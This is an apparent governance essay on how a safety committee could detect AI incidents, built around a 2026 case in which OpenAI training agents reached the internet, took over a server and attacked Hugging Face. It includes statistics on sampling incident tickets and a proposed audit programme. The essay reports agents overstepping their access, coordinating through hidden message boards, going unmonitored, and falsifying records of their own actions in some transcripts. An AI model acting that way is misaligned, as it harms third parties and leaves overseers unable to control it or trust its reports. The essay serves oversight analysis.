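Engineers can also be guarded when no manager is present. The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed wrote that communications about the firings were making current employees "afraid to speak" up, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI disputes their account of the dismissals, and nobody has published a survey of their former colleagues. But if they are right, a company could learn little even if it held every interview in private. The best check is to compare engineers' answers with the logs.

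Records that survive can still be wrong. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the METR and Redwood report on the Hugging Face incident, found that agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions in roughly 7% of the transcripts examined. The changes were small, but a right holder should check important transcripts against a second source, such as network logs.

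### What a sample of tickets can prove

Suppose that engineers at an invented company opened 60 incident tickets in May and that 45 of them reached the committee. Coverage is the second number divided by the first:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{45}{60} = 75\%$$

A ticket "reaches" the committee if someone acting for the committee receives enough detail to ask a question about it, even if the committee never discusses it.

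Coverage of serious incidents can also be lower than the overall figure. If ten of the 60 tickets were serious and only six of those arrived, coverage was 60% for serious incidents and 78% for the rest. Engineers or their managers usually decide which tickets count as serious, so the committee should read all 15 missing tickets and judge for itself.

A large developer may open thousands of tickets a year, too many to trace one by one. The committee can have someone check whether each ticket in a random sample reached it. Even if all the tickets in a sample of 20 did, some of the others may not have.

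If a share *p* of all tickets never arrives, the chance that *n* randomly chosen tickets all arrived is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The largest share that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\text{so}\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For a sample of 20 tickets, *p* is about 14%. If more than 14% of all tickets were going missing, a sample of 20 would include no missing tickets less than 5% of the time. For 60 tickets, *p* is about 5%, and getting it down to 1% takes about 300 tickets. Dividing three by the number of tickets gives nearly the same answers.

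The formula assumes that the tracker is much larger than the sample. If the tracker held only 60 tickets, checking all of them would show exactly how many were missing, and a sample of 20 with none missing would show, at the same confidence, that at most six of the 60 were missing.

A small sample is much more useful for detecting a bad system than for confirming a good one. If a quarter of tickets go missing, as in the example, a sample of 20 from a large tracker would have none missing only about three times in a thousand, compared with almost a quarter of the time for a sample of five. If one ticket in the sample of 20 is missing, the true share of missing tickets could be as high as 22%.

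These figures are reliable only if whoever draws the sample picks the 20 tickets at random from the full list. If a manager chooses them, the results can't be generalized to the other tickets. Sampling tickets also misses any incident for which nobody opened one.

### The Hugging Face incident as a test

The table below considers what an access right would have changed in the Hugging Face break-in. Most of the dates come from OpenAI's August 2026 incident report. The METR and Redwood report covers 8 to 13 July in more depth. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) adds the June training run, which OpenAI staff described at a security conference. The last column is a judgement about what the model clause, or a duty to notify the committee, could have done.

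| Date in 2026 | What people or systems recorded | Who knew | What they decided | What could have carried it further |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | Agents in training began leaving one another messages on an internal server | Nobody, as far as OpenAI's report shows | Nothing | A right to search agent transcripts |
| About 26 May | Agents reached the internet, and a team noticed forbidden access and the message board | An internal team that OpenAI doesn't name | Not public | A ticket copied to the safety function, or an interview with the team |
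| 11 June | OpenAI began training a more persistent model, which could read earlier messages | Not public | To start the run | A right to read the plans for the run and notes on earlier incidents |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to a cyber evaluation and the message board | On-call responders | The evaluation did not have to stop | Alerts, and the reasons for closing them, copied to the safety function |
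| 4–5 July | The server crashed, and responders found that an intruder had administrator control | Incident responders | To take the server offline, keep its storage and revoke the agents' credentials | Same-day notice to the committee |
| 7 July | OpenAI had rebuilt the server with new restrictions | Not public | To resume cyber evaluations | A right to question whoever approved the restart |
| 8–13 July | Agents returned to the internet and attacked Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI, by its own account | Nothing | A right to search live transcripts, if anyone had been looking |
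| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced an attack | OpenAI staff, who did not yet know the cause | To ask Hugging Face, as a customer, about OpenAI's data | Nothing, since the news was public |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led responders to the evaluation and to Hugging Face credentials | Responders, then executives | To stop the evaluation and inform Hugging Face | Same-day notice to the committee |

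About 54 days passed between the team's observation in late May and the first steps to stop the evaluation in July. OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

### Failures of access and failures of understanding

The observation in late May looks most like a failure of access. A team saw agents on the internet more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI's report does not record the team telling anyone else. If the team had opened a ticket, an automatic copy could have reached the safety function the same day, but if it wrote nothing down, safety staff could have learned what it saw only by talking to its members.

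On 27 June the responders had the important facts but misjudged them. The evaluation asked agents to find and exploit security holes, so suspicious traffic may have looked like part of the exercise. OpenAI now says that recognising such behaviour can take expertise from several teams, including alignment and security. Access would have given safety staff a chance to challenge the responders' judgement, though they might have agreed with it.

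Both kinds of failure seem to have occurred in early July. The responders had linked the alert to the message board on 27 June, but according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident detection and response were not aware on 5 and 6 July of the board or of the significance of the agents' messages. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. A safety researcher who could open both the June alert and the July incident file would have had good reason to question the restart, which makes this the strongest case for an access right in the chronology.

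The problem during the attack itself was that nobody was watching. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI has acknowledged that the monitors that read its models' reasoning did not run on these evaluations. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. A right to read those messages and files would have helped only if someone had been assigned to read them.

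The table includes only the signals that turned out to matter, which makes them look more obvious than they were. OpenAI's staff presumably saw other alerts in those weeks that came to nothing. Judging the responders fairly would require knowing how many of those there were, and how often stopping an evaluation would have been unnecessary.

The incident also shows how hard it can be to tell whether a company has destroyed records. According to Willison's summary of the conference talk, OpenAI deleted the agents' messages after the July crash. OpenAI later reported that it had preserved the server's storage. Both accounts can be true if staff kept a copy before clearing the live system, but the public doesn't know how complete the copy is or whether safety staff could search it. Several state attorneys general have since asked OpenAI to preserve internal documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI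 saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

### What the public record leaves out

Outsiders must rely on OpenAI's own account for most of what happened in May and June. Wijk and colleagues concentrated on 7 to 13 July. They did not cover the earlier incidents in training or how OpenAI investigated, and they did not see or check OpenAI's report before it came out. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that the report contains essentially none of the reasoning of OpenAI's employees. For example, it gives the decision of 27 June but not the arguments for it. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it responds to alignment incidents, so it may have more to disclose.

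The record has the least information about the Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI's report describes the committee's general role and says that the investigation went through the company's governance processes, but gives no date for when the committee first heard of any event in the table. *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency* (Shah, 2026) reports that by 27 July a spokesperson was saying the committee was overseeing the review. The committee was therefore involved within a week of OpenAI's discovery that its own agents were responsible. There is no public information on whether it knew anything in May, June or early July, so nobody outside can calculate its coverage of the warnings.

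OpenAI has since announced a new procedure for escalating misaligned behaviour. It will set triggers by severity, name the teams that must respond, and specify who may pause an activity and who may approve its restart. These decisions went wrong on 27 June and 7 July. The four elements OpenAI lists do not include telling the committee, so a developer copying the procedure should add that requirement, with a deadline.

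### California's allegations

The lawsuit that California filed on 16 November 2026 could fill some of these gaps. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped the testing environment, although it had assured the public of strict control and constant oversight. The complaint describes the attack as the predictable result of an internal culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. It also alleges that OpenAI violated its internal policies and continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak.

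The state makes these allegations "based on information and belief", which means that it has yet to prove them. The decisions of 27 June and 7 July are consistent with the claim about culture, but also with an honest mistake by people who did not understand what they were seeing. Documents that staff wrote at the time could help distinguish the two, and the state can demand them if the case goes ahead.

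According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted more than 80 losses of control but had publicly disclosed only 27 of them. If both numbers are right and count the same kind of event, the public heard about at most roughly a third of the incidents. This is similar to a coverage rate, but it doesn't show how many incidents reached the committee. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are cases the company itself reported, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been minor, and a company that looks harder for incidents will find more.

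OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address misaligned behaviour since the incident. He cited its technical report, the independent report, stronger safeguards and a framework for identifying when agents act against the company's instructions or goals.

The state is asking the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, make it give up profits from the alleged violations, and impose a penalty of $2,500 on each defendant for each proven violation. No court has ruled on any of the claims. If California wins or settles, the judgment or settlement could require OpenAI to report incidents to the committee within a fixed time, and the Attorney General could enforce that requirement.

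### A short test programme

A developer can find out whether its access right works without waiting for an incident or a lawsuit. The committee can run three tests and publish the results once a year. It should put someone outside management, such as an external auditor, in charge of the tests.

The first test is a quarterly trial request. The tester chooses a record she already has, such as an incident ticket with its full edit history from the safety function's archive. A right holder then asks the engineers' team for the same record in the ordinary way. The tester compares the two versions and notes how long the answer took, what was missing and whether a manager found out. At least one request a year should fall in the week before a release, when executives have the strongest reason to delay an answer.

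For an unannounced interview, the tester picks a name at random from everyone who worked on a recent training run, including contractors. She asks which incident in the past three months worried that person most, whom they told, and whether anyone has advised them what to say to safety staff. She then looks for the incident in the tracker and the committee's papers, which can reveal incidents that were never logged. A sudden invitation may alarm an engineer, so the company should tell all staff in advance that these interviews happen and that people are chosen at random.

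In a simulated refusal, the general counsel and the committee's chair agree that the counsel will object to a request on a weak ground, such as trade secrecy. Nobody else knows it is a drill. The tester then checks whether the company and the reviewer meet each deadline in the procedure for disputes. In some years the reviewer should deliberately miss the deadline, to test whether the locked folder still opens to the right holder. The drill can't show whether the general counsel would object honestly in a real case. The tester should never use a request whose delay could be dangerous.

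The annual report should give the five measures, the results of the tests and what the committee did about each failure. Not For Private Gain calls for OpenAI's first progress report to explain how the company told the committee about safety incidents and how the committee responded. It also requests specific numbers on the committee's staff and funding, which outsiders could compare from year to year.

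Coverage figures should include the sample size, because "All sampled tickets reached the committee" could describe five tickets or five hundred. It would be more useful to write, "We checked 60 of 2,400 tickets, 57 had reached the committee, and two of the missing three concerned the same training run." The committee can remove technical secrets from the published version, but the auditor should confirm the numbers. If the company passes every test two years running, the tester should make the tests harder, for example by requesting archived records or interviewing people who have left.
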